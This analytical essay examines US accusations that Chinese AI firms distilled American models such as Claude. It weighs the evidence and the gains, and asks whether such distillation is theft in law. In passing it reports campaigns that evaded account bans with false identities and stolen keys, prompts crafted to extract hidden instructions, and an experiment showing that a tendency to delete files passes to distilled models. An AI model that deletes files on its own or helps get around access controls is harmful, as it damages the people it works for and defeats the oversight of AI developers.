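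Some support for the distillation accusations comes from China. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also reports that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread. Neither identified a particular campaign.

Several Chinese companies have very likely trained on the output of American models on a large scale. The claims about particular models and quantities are less certain, and the case that distillation was the core of these companies' work is weaker still. A count of requests cannot show how much of a model's ability came from them. Toner, who considers the evidence of distillation strong, told the Senate that the practice was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

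In the version of its R1 research paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's output but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text generated by OpenAI's models. That reply covers only the early models. At Moonshot, one employee mocked the timetable, and a company representative denied that Kimi K3 replicated other models through distillation. None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

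### What did the Chinese government know?

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. In US intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and the agencies published no evidence for this assessment. They also left unclear when the government became aware. Any official who read the news knew of the accusations by September 2026, so the claim is informative only if the government knew earlier and from its own sources.

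The Chinese government could have learned of distillation campaigns by monitoring resellers' traffic. CNAS cites a House Select Committee finding that some large resellers send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which have links to the state, and Chinese law requires such carriers to cooperate with the security services. This doesn't show that the government monitored the traffic, and even if it knew about a campaign, it may not have ordered it.

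Anthropic's report gives some reason to doubt that the Chinese government was in charge, at least of the relayed requests, since it would be very unlikely to send military surveillance records to an American company. China's internet regulator has since opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the user data that Anthropic says they sent to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

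## How much Chinese models gain from distillation

Anthropic's counts suggest how many requests Chinese companies sent, but not how much their models improved as a result. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the American models' answers and once without. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this, because it would take the company's base model, its private training data, the distilled answers, and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot or DeepSeek could try a smaller version of the experiment on its own models, but neither is known to have published one using American data.

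A Chinese company that lost access to Claude would look for the next best data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, points out that American developers buy worked solutions from human experts through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and that China has plenty of people who could write them. Chinese companies probably distill, as Zyphra does, because models are much cheaper than people. If so, Claude's answers mostly save a Chinese company money and time, and the gain from distillation is smaller than a comparison with no data at all would suggest.

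Comparing finished models also shows little about how much Chinese models gain from distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This could be because coding skill is easier to extract through distillation, or because Chinese labs chose to spend scarce chips on the skills that customers pay for.

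### How much data, and at what price

Nathan Lambert published his estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, the day after Anthropic's February accusations. He guessed that each exchange came to 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and counted only the exchanges by MiniMax and Moonshot. Leaving out DeepSeek hardly changes the total, because it accounted for about 1 per cent of the 16 million exchanges.

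CNAS took its figure of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's fine-tuning data from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which multiplied 800,000 examples by an assumed 8,000 tokens each. DeepSeek later reported in an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that there were 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The table applies Lambert's guess to five of Anthropic's counts and assumes a price of $15 per million tokens.

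| Company and period | Exchanges | Tokens (billions) | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February account | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.3–0.9 | $22,500–$56,000 |
| Moonshot, February account | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 8–20 | $0.5–1.3 million |
| MiniMax, February account | 13 million | 130–325 | 30–75 | $2–4.9 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days of July | 12.1 million | 121–303 | 28–70 | $1.8–4.5 million |
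| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,510–3,775 | 350–880 | $23–57 million |

Even with the corrected figure, none of the three companies' counts in the February account is large enough to match CNAS's "orders of magnitude." Only Alibaba's count, which Anthropic published after the CNAS paper, is that large. DeepSeek's alleged volume in July casts doubt on Lambert's February judgment that the company's use of Claude would have a negligible effect.

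All the token counts for the exchanges probably overstate how much training data they provided. They include prompts, failures and data-cleaning jobs, whereas R1's 4.3 billion tokens are what remained after DeepSeek discarded wrong and unreadable answers. In a long coding session, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so the same text can be counted many times. Even so, a tenth of MiniMax's tokens would be 13 to 33 billion. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset for teaching models to reason, has about 10 billion, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, and Lambert's team used 20 billion to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. MiniMax could have discarded most of what it collected and still had enough to make a difference to its models.

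R1's data is also an imperfect measure of how much Chinese models gain from distillation, because DeepSeek reports that it generated the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples with an earlier version of its own model. The dataset shows that turning a good base model into a reasoning model takes little text, and that a capable company can produce that text itself.

At $15 per million tokens, Lambert's range of token estimates would have cost $2.25 million to $6 million. That is probably too high, because developers charge less for input than for output. If four-fifths of the tokens were input, priced at a fifth of the output rate as Anthropic does for Claude, the cost falls to between $0.8 million and $2.2 million. Resellers and shared subscriptions would reduce it further.

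These sums weaken CNAS's argument that well-run companies in a fierce market would not go to such trouble if distillation were not helping them. That is likely true, but even a small improvement would justify spending a few million dollars. The companies may also get more than the price suggests. Lambert describes an API as a way to buy computing power by the token, which is useful to a company that has money but cannot get enough chips.

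### Experiments on small models

Researchers have measured the effect of distillation directly on models small enough to train cheaply. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters, on reasoning text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3.4 per cent. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the reasoning text raised the score from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent, but training on questions and answers alone raised it to 11 per cent.

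The GSM8K result overstates how much the model gained. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scores about 78 per cent, so the starting score was near zero mostly because the model had not yet learned how to respond to a question. Training on the frontier models' text taught it to use ability it largely had already.

*DistillGuard* (2026) used a better student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with a larger Qwen model as the teacher. The student's maths score fell slightly, from 68.4 to 67.8 per cent, and its coding score fell from 94.5 to 91.5. When the researchers trained the student on the teacher's answers without the reasoning, its maths score fell to 31.4. The student probably had less to learn from a teacher in the same model family, and each experiment ran for only about 15 hours on a single chip. But Lambert also reports that researchers have often seen a strong teacher's outputs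 make a student worse.

DeepSeek got much larger gains when it fine-tuned several Qwen2.5 models on R1's data. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics exam for school students, against 79.8 for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that models trained in the ordinary way needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the distilled models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH, they needed hundreds of times as much or more.

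DeepSeek also came close to running the missing test. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. That version scored 47 per cent on AIME, more than 25 points below the distilled one. The gap was 7 points on GPQA (55 against 62) and less than 3 on MATH. A single figure for the benefit of distillation would therefore mean little, because the benefit depends so much on the skill tested and on how far behind the student model is.

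Epoch AI concludes that distillation might let a company use several times less compute across a broad range of skills, though it calls this a weak guess. It doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one ingredient of Olmo 3, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

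### Why the gain may be smaller at the frontier

A Chinese developer that is a few months behind has less to learn from Claude than a small Qwen model had to learn from R1. It also depends more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts, because they record choices that the model being trained would not have made.

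Buying the tokens for reinforcement learning from an American developer would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimated that the first round of this training for R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens, though the number could be half that. At $15 per million, 2 trillion tokens would have cost $30 million, compared with about $1 million for DeepSeek to generate them and train on its own chips. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without giving it any worked examples first. It reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. This suggests that a company can do this kind of training without distilled reasoning, though starting with it is convenient.

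In August, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. He thinks it helps most when a company enters a new field, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, where American models were far ahead. A few good solutions can get a model to the point where reinforcement learning starts to work. Even then, the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from. Researchers who build open datasets have struggled to make use of the newest models, and sometimes a smaller one works better.

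Lambert also thought Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3. His view and the later accusation by the NSA, CISA and FBI can both be true only if Moonshot used Fable's answers but gained little from them. The agencies did not estimate the effect.

The main exception is using Claude to grade a student model's attempts, because the student still learns from its own work. Lambert dismissed this as messy and pointed to the small number of samples in Anthropic's February account. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a better grader improves a Chinese model, but DeepSeek's larger volumes later on make a meaningful effect more plausible.

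### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The three agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development. But the scale shows only that the companies found distillation useful, not that it was essential. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a US official who called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each side has reasons to favour its own version.

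Chinese engineers' comments are more useful for understanding how distillation helps than how much it helps. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team could keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it many times. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Their warning, like Wang Xiang's remark about "shortcuts", is good evidence that some Chinese researchers worry about dependence, but it does not show how dependent the leading companies are.

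The timing fits the agencies' claim poorly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 publication from a Washington think tank, compares the two countries' best models on Epoch AI's general index. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before then, and the gap widened while the campaigns were supposedly under way. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap may have widened because American developers sped up. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains.

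Chinese developers also benefit from American inputs other than distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, purchased training environments and returning staff. They call distillation's influence plausibly significant, but even evidence that half of a Chinese model's ability came from the United States would not show how much of it came from distillation.

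Fudan University's commentary replies that a company cannot copy a model's architecture or efficiency from its answers. It cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model must keep in memory about the text so far. This is a strong point, because the text an API customer sees does not reveal how the seller's model stores it. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's V3 clearly outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B with about half the training compute, and credited the difference to architectural improvements.

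Other parts of the reply are weaker. The commentary presents mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, as a Chinese achievement, although Google researchers had applied it to language models years before DeepSeek refined it. It also attributes the companies' breakthroughs partly to high-quality domestic data but offers no evidence. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) likewise credits the catch-up to algorithms, architecture and efficiency. But he adds that American companies are now trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which will force their pursuers to rely more on their own data and methods. This suggests that the pursuers have been relying on American ones.

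The two sides are mostly talking about different stages of development. A better architecture lets a company get more from its chips, while distilled answers improve its training data. A model with an original design can still get some of its coding skill from Claude. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, is an American example. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the company pre-trained Inkling independently but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes other American developers building on Chinese open models. Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so the permission was different, but permission doesn't affect how much one model contributes to another. Few people would call Kimi the core of Inkling on this evidence.

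Distillation is probably a valuable way to speed up parts of post-training, and a small company entering a new field may depend on it heavily. The evidence does not support calling it the main source of Chinese progress. A successful American crackdown on distillation would better show how much Chinese labs depend on it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a crackdown would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent developers most, since large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own. However, the tighter chip controls of November 2026 would make it hard to tell which measure had caused a slowdown.

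### Can a distilled model overtake its teacher?

According to the White House memorandum of April 2026, models built by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

Simple imitation tends to leave the student behind the teacher, as it did with every Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. But a developer can select which answers the student imitates. If the teacher solves a problem 40 per cent of the time, asking it eight times gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, and the student can train on that one alone. The developer can also combine the best answers from several teachers and then continue with reinforcement learning, which is not limited by the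 teacher's ability. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to distillation from Opus inside the company.

It is easier for a Chinese developer to surpass the model it distills than to surpass the American company that made it. By the time the Chinese developer has collected answers, trained on them and released its own model, the American company may have a better one, perhaps still unreleased. To take the lead, the Chinese developer would need advances of its own. Distillation could still help, because chips it does not need for catching up can be used for research.

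### Do safeguards carry over?

ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that, in the same memorandum, Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". "Strip" is slightly misleading, since the new model never had Claude's protections. Training on Claude's answers, however many, cannot reproduce the separate classifiers that screen Claude's requests. The new model could learn to refuse requests if the training data contained refusals, but a company collecting solutions to coding problems will gather few of them and has good reason to discard those it does. Unless the company adds its own safety training, the new model can learn to solve coding problems without learning to refuse harmful requests.

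Some habits pass from teacher to student even when nobody intended to copy them. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher model a strong tendency to delete files, then trained students on records of the teacher doing apparently safe tasks. A student with 8 billion parameters chose deletion 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent without this training. The rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent between training runs, but the effect persisted in a model four times larger (22.8 against 6.6 per cent). Filtering out the examples that show a bad habit therefore may not remove it.

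There is little reason to expect caution to spread from Claude to Chinese models in the same way, because researchers have mostly seen this hidden transfer between models that share a base, which Claude and Kimi do not. Anthropic found that simple techniques often defeat the safeguards of GLM-5.3. This finding is equally consistent with distillation that copied skills but not refusals and with Zhipu having put less work into safety training, and testing the finished model cannot show which explanation is right.

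## Whether distillation without permission is theft

American officials often call unauthorized distillation theft. In spring 2026, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese companies' efforts "to steal intellectual property" from American AI labs, according to a Reuters report cited in a Fudan University commentary. The commentary rejects the word "theft" and describes training on a stronger model's output as established industry practice. How much the companies gained does not settle the matter, since both theft and legitimate use can yield a lot or a little.

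The argument for calling it theft goes roughly like this:

1. A model's capabilities belong to the developer that built it.
2. The model's answers carry those capabilities.
3. Taking the answers by deception, against the developer's terms, is wrong.
4. Therefore, distillation without permission is theft.

### Do capabilities belong to the developer?

Some AI researchers assume that distillation without permission is theft. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of work on image and video models, counts a model's "capability profiles" among its developer's protected assets, along with the weights and training recipes.

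Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that developers own much less than this. They think copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor its answers, and they find it hard to say what developers sell beyond the computing power that produces the answers. A developer can keep its weights secret and sue anyone who steals them. But people do not normally own abilities, such as skill at fixing software. A chess school, for example, cannot stop a rival from training equally good players.

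One reply is that the property is everything the model learned in training, which cost billions of dollars and which the developer offers only through controlled access. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) quotes an analysis along these lines. This is a good reason to protect the developer's investment, but the property described is essentially the weights, which a distiller never gets. The student model has different weights that produce similar behaviour in some areas.

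Lawmakers could create a right over a model's behaviour. In 1996 the European Union gave database makers a right that protects their investment even when the contents are not creative. OpenAI now faces such a claim from the Dutch company Icecat, which announced in December 2026 that it was suing over its database, according to China Economic Net's *Dutch technology company sues OpenAI over alleged database and copyright infringement* (2026). American law has no equivalent right for databases or models.

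### Do the answers carry the capabilities?

A model's outputs carry some of its capabilities, but Toner stressed that they do not carry the whole model. According to Fudan University, Nathan Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation. As he describes it, a company buys raw material and still has to do the training itself.

Supporters of the theft argument can answer that taking part of something is still taking it, especially when the distiller picks the most valuable part. But if every answer contains part of Claude's ability, Anthropic sells those parts to all its customers. A programmer who learns a new technique from Claude also takes some of that ability, and nobody calls that theft. The difference between the distiller and the programmer must therefore lie in the distiller's purpose and how it got the answers.

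### Is the taking wrong?

Breaking a company's terms of use is not always wrong. Companies write these terms without negotiating with customers, few of whom read them, and a ban on building competing products mainly serves the seller. Henderson and Lemley call such bans "noxious as a matter of public policy".

Using false identities and stolen payment cards is wrong whatever the terms of service say. Anthropic may choose its customers, and a buyer who lies about who they are takes that choice away. But this supports a charge of deception rather than theft. If a school bans someone and he enrols under a false name, he deceives the school without stealing what he learns there.

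Distillers can't rely much on the argument that the developer still has its model afterwards, because the owner of a copied trade secret also still has the secret, and Congress calls that copying theft. Whether distillation is legally theft or some other offence therefore depends on the details of several existing laws.

### Trade secrets

An answer that Anthropic sells to any customer is not a secret by itself, and reverse engineering is lawful. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, point out that the code of an online service can remain fully protected because customers never receive it, though they can still study how the service behaves. Distillation is a way of learning from that behavior.

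Mandel and colleagues add that buying a device to analyse it is proper, but stealing one is not. A company that pays for Claude under its own name resembles the buyer, and one that uses a stolen card resembles the thief. A company that pays in full under a false name falls somewhere between the two.

The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life insurance prices and let the public request individual quotes on a website. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that this could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The same court upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024. Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

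The comparison has two weaknesses. Compulife's quotes came from an existing secret database, so anyone who collected enough of them had a copy of a large part of it. Claude generates new text for each answer, and no number of answers amounts to a copy of its weights. Compulife also offered its quotes to individual people, whereas an API exists so that programs can send requests in bulk, and developers charge by volume. It would be odd for a developer to sell answers this way and then object that no human could have requested so many.

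Deceiving a company by using false accounts probably counts as improper means, but it does not turn information that was not secret into a secret.

Developers have a stronger claim over what they deliberately hide, such as reasoning traces. A company that uses deceptive prompts to extract them gets something ordinary customers cannot buy. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court might treat this as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. A 2025 lawsuit came close to these questions when OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of using a doctor's credentials to access its medical chatbot and then crafting prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. *Defending the Algorithm* (2026), a DRI article for defence lawyers, lists the case among the first shaping this area of law. People had written those instructions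 and kept them hidden, so even a win for OpenEvidence would have done little to clarify the legal status of a chatbot's ordinary answers.

As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published ruling on whether distillation misappropriates a trade secret. The main trade secret case between two frontier developers, xAI's suit against OpenAI, concerned staff and source code. In June, a federal judge dismissed it for the second time, finding that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

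A ruling that distillation is trade secret theft could also expose American companies to liability. Tishler asks whether the "reason to know" standard in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would apply to a start-up that builds on an open model without knowing that its developer had distilled it. The US government publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, so a start-up that uses one of their models would find it harder to claim ignorance.

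### Breach of contract

Distillers who agreed to a developer's terms have very likely broken them. OpenAI's 2023 terms forbade using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Google's had a similar rule. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms prohibited developing any competing product or service. It is less certain whether a court would enforce such a ban.

American courts disagree about whether a company can use a contract to restrict the use of material in which it holds no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup refused to let the social network X use its terms to stop a company from scraping public posts. X's users had written the posts, and he held that X could not use state law to build a private copyright system over them. Henderson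 and Lemley think AI developers' bans on using model outputs to build competing models have the same flaw, and that some may also break competition law. Their view is plausible but untested, and a court that follows *ProCD* could easily disagree.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from resellers, as Anthropic alleges, the resellers may have broken a contract with Anthropic, but SenseTime may never have had one. Anthropic would have to show that SenseTime induced or joined in the resellers' breach.

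Damages would also be hard to calculate, because the developer usually received its normal fee for the answers. It could claim the profits it lost to the competing model, but it would have to show how much of the competitor's success came from distillation, which nobody has managed to measure.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use at work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because his purpose was improper but he had not entered a part of the system that was off limits to him. A company with a valid Claude account that trains a model on Claude's answers, in violation of Anthropic's terms, is in much the same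 position.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling is of limited help to distillers because anyone could view those profiles without a password, whereas API customers need an account and a key. A judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

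A better precedent for developers is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a company that combined people's social media accounts, logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. It continued after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, and the court held that this violated the Act. Mandel and colleagues think this line of cases would apply fully to AI tools that enter password-protected sites against the operator's express wishes. A Chinese company that returned under new names after Anthropic had banned its accounts would be in a similar position. Using access keys stolen from other customers would be an even clearer violation. A company's first account under a false name is the difficult case, because Anthropic's system did let the customer in.

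Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the Act may fit the conduct more directly than trade secret law does, because of the fraudulent credentials. Henderson and Lemley expected the Act to be of little use to developers, but they were writing in 2024 about customers who break terms of use, before Anthropic described bans, replacement accounts and stolen keys.

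### Wire fraud

Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through a lie that matters to the victim's decision. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The lie clearly mattered here, because Anthropic does not knowingly sell Claude to Chinese companies.

Paying the full price would not necessarily be a defence. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won public painting work after falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions even though prosecutors had not shown that the contractor meant the client to lose money.

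However, the painting contractor was after money, while a distiller pays money and receives text. Prosecutors would have to show that the answers, or the computing service that produced them, were Anthropic's property. Anthropic's loss of the right to choose its customers alone would not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving people of information they need for a business decision is not property fraud. The Court has long treated confidential business information as property, so prosecutors would have a stronger argument about hidden reasoning traces than about ordinary answers. Their case would be much easier if the distiller used stolen payment cards, because someone would have lost money.

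### Copyright

Copyright is probably the weakest basis for a claim. The US Copyright Office will not register text that a machine produced without a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that an author must be human. OpenAI also assigns whatever rights it might have in the output to the user. Anthropic does so only for users who comply with its terms, so it could argue that distillers never received those rights, but it probably has no copyright in the output in the first place.

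If the answers were protected by copyright, developers could cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025). A start-up had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters, and the court held that it could not rely on fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the court ruled this way mainly because the start-up was building a substitute for the original product. A Chinese company that trains a Claude competitor on Claude's answers is doing much the same thing, although people, not a model, wrote the Thomson Reuters summaries.

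### Why has no developer sued?

As of early December 2026, no American developer was publicly known to have sued a Chinese one over distillation. Anthropic's action against Alibaba was a letter to senators, although a Chinese expert interviewed by Chen and Zhang accused Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly.

Collecting damages in China would be difficult. That may explain the lack of suits against smaller companies, but it is a weaker explanation for Alibaba, which is listed in New York and does business in the United States. Developers also have reasons to avoid a ruling. Henderson and Lemley point out that if a developer persuaded a court to enforce its terms, it would help the many websites whose terms forbid scraping. A defendant could also demand evidence about how the developer collected its training data. A developer can avoid both risks by closing accounts and asking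 the government for sanctions instead of suing.

### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their models on other people's work, much of it without permission. Anthropic allegedly downloaded about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had also decided the X case, ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but let the claims over the pirated copies go ahead. According to Fudan University, Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion to settle those claims, in what is widely described as the largest known US copyright settlement. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies the following February, Elon Musk mocked the complaint, saying Anthropic had itself stolen the material from human programmers.

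Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors also accuse Musk's own company, xAI, of piracy in training Grok. More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending in the United States by mid-2026, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

There is also at least one admitted case of an American developer distilling another's models. While testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026, Musk said that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Tishler notes that validation, or checking a model's answers against another model's, can look very similar to distillation from outside. But Semafor also understood Musk to be admitting to some distillation. A weaker case is a 2023 news report that Google had trained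 its chatbot Bard on ChatGPT conversations, which Google denied.

China's commerce ministry extended the charge to American companies in July 2026, saying that many had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The statement came days after Washington threatened sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). The claim is probably true, since American companies build openly on Chinese models, but those models' licences often allow distillation. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that expressly permits it.

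Not everyone in China distills rival models. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from the practice and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is not among the companies Anthropic has accused. If the report is right, at least one large Chinese company saw a reason to abstain well before the United States threatened sanctions.

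The hypocrisy charge fails as a defence of distillation. Even if Anthropic wronged authors, that would not entitle DeepSeek to wrong Anthropic, and the authors would gain nothing from it. The charge is much stronger against the developers' legal position. They argue in court that a model may learn from text without its owner's permission because learning differs from copying. Henderson and Lemley object that the same companies use their terms of use to deny competitors a similar argument about their own models' output, which no person wrote and probably nobody owns.

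Developers can answer that a chatbot does not replace a novel the way Kimi replaces Claude. The Thomson Reuters ruling gives this distinction some support. But the distinction helps developers less against news publishers and programming websites, which say that people now ask a chatbot instead of visiting them.

### Do deception and military use make a difference?

A Just Security article takes the hypocrisy charge seriously but replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, that American developers who infringe copyright can be held responsible in US courts, and that Chinese companies' models can end up with the Chinese military.

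Deception does distinguish the campaigns from ordinary scraping. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. In December 2025 a judge ruled, in a case against OpenAI, that ignoring such a file does not count as circumventing a technical protection under US copyright law (Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Ignoring a request is different from inventing customers to get past a ban. But deception does not distinguish the campaigns from downloading pirated books, where the source was unlawful and the authors received nothing at the time, while some distillers at least paid. Reddit also alleges in a lawsuit that Anthropic's bots kept visiting its site after Anthropic said it had blocked them, which, if true, is also a kind of deception.

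Anthropic has had to answer for its conduct in court, and the Chinese companies have not. That difference may justify government action against companies that cannot be reached through lawsuits, but it does not bear on whether their conduct was wrong. The argument for government action would also be more persuasive if a developer had tried to sue Alibaba and failed.

A Just Security article gives substantial evidence of Chinese military interest, citing dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But the danger of military use would be the same if DeepSeek had developed every ability itself, and it would be absent if a Chinese company distilled Claude to write better advertisements. The argument also applies to American companies, since OpenAI, Google and xAI all won contracts with the US Defense Department in 2025. Few of the people whose writing trained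 those companies' models, some of them presumably Chinese, agreed to military use.

The Just Security article largely accepts the charge that American developers are hypocritical. It bases its case for government action on national security rather than on the developers' commercial innocence. That case holds even if the charge is true, but it gives up the claim that theft is what matters.

### Three separate claims

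People who call distillation theft may mean that it breaks a contract, that it is a crime, or that it threatens national security, and any of these can be true without the others.

| Case | Breaks a contract? | A crime? | A security threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American start-up trains a rival chatbot on answers from its own paid Claude account | Yes, if the terms are enforceable | Very unlikely | No |
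| A criminal runs a homework service on a stolen Claude key | Not if he never accepted the terms | Yes | No |
| A Chinese military laboratory trains a hacking model on output from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b | No | Not because of the distillation | Yes |
| A Chinese company trains on Claude transcripts bought from a reseller | The reseller probably does | Depends on what the company knew | Depends on the model and its users |
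| A Chinese company distills Claude's hacking skills through false accounts, returning after each ban | Yes, if the terms are enforceable | Quite possibly computer or wire fraud | Yes |

CNAS combines these claims in its definition of "adversarial distillation", which requires both unauthorized access to American systems and a link to a foreign adversary. Under this definition, xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models could not be adversarial, regardless of how xAI got the answers. The definition suits a paper on national security, but it cannot show that the Chinese companies committed a worse offence than xAI.

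The White House makes all three claims at once. In his memorandum, Kratsios accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but describes proxy accounts, the exposure of "proprietary information" and the extraction of American capabilities as parts of a single campaign (Axios). A Just Security article also refers to "industrial-scale theft", but doubts that model outputs qualify as trade secrets and prefers relying on national security powers.

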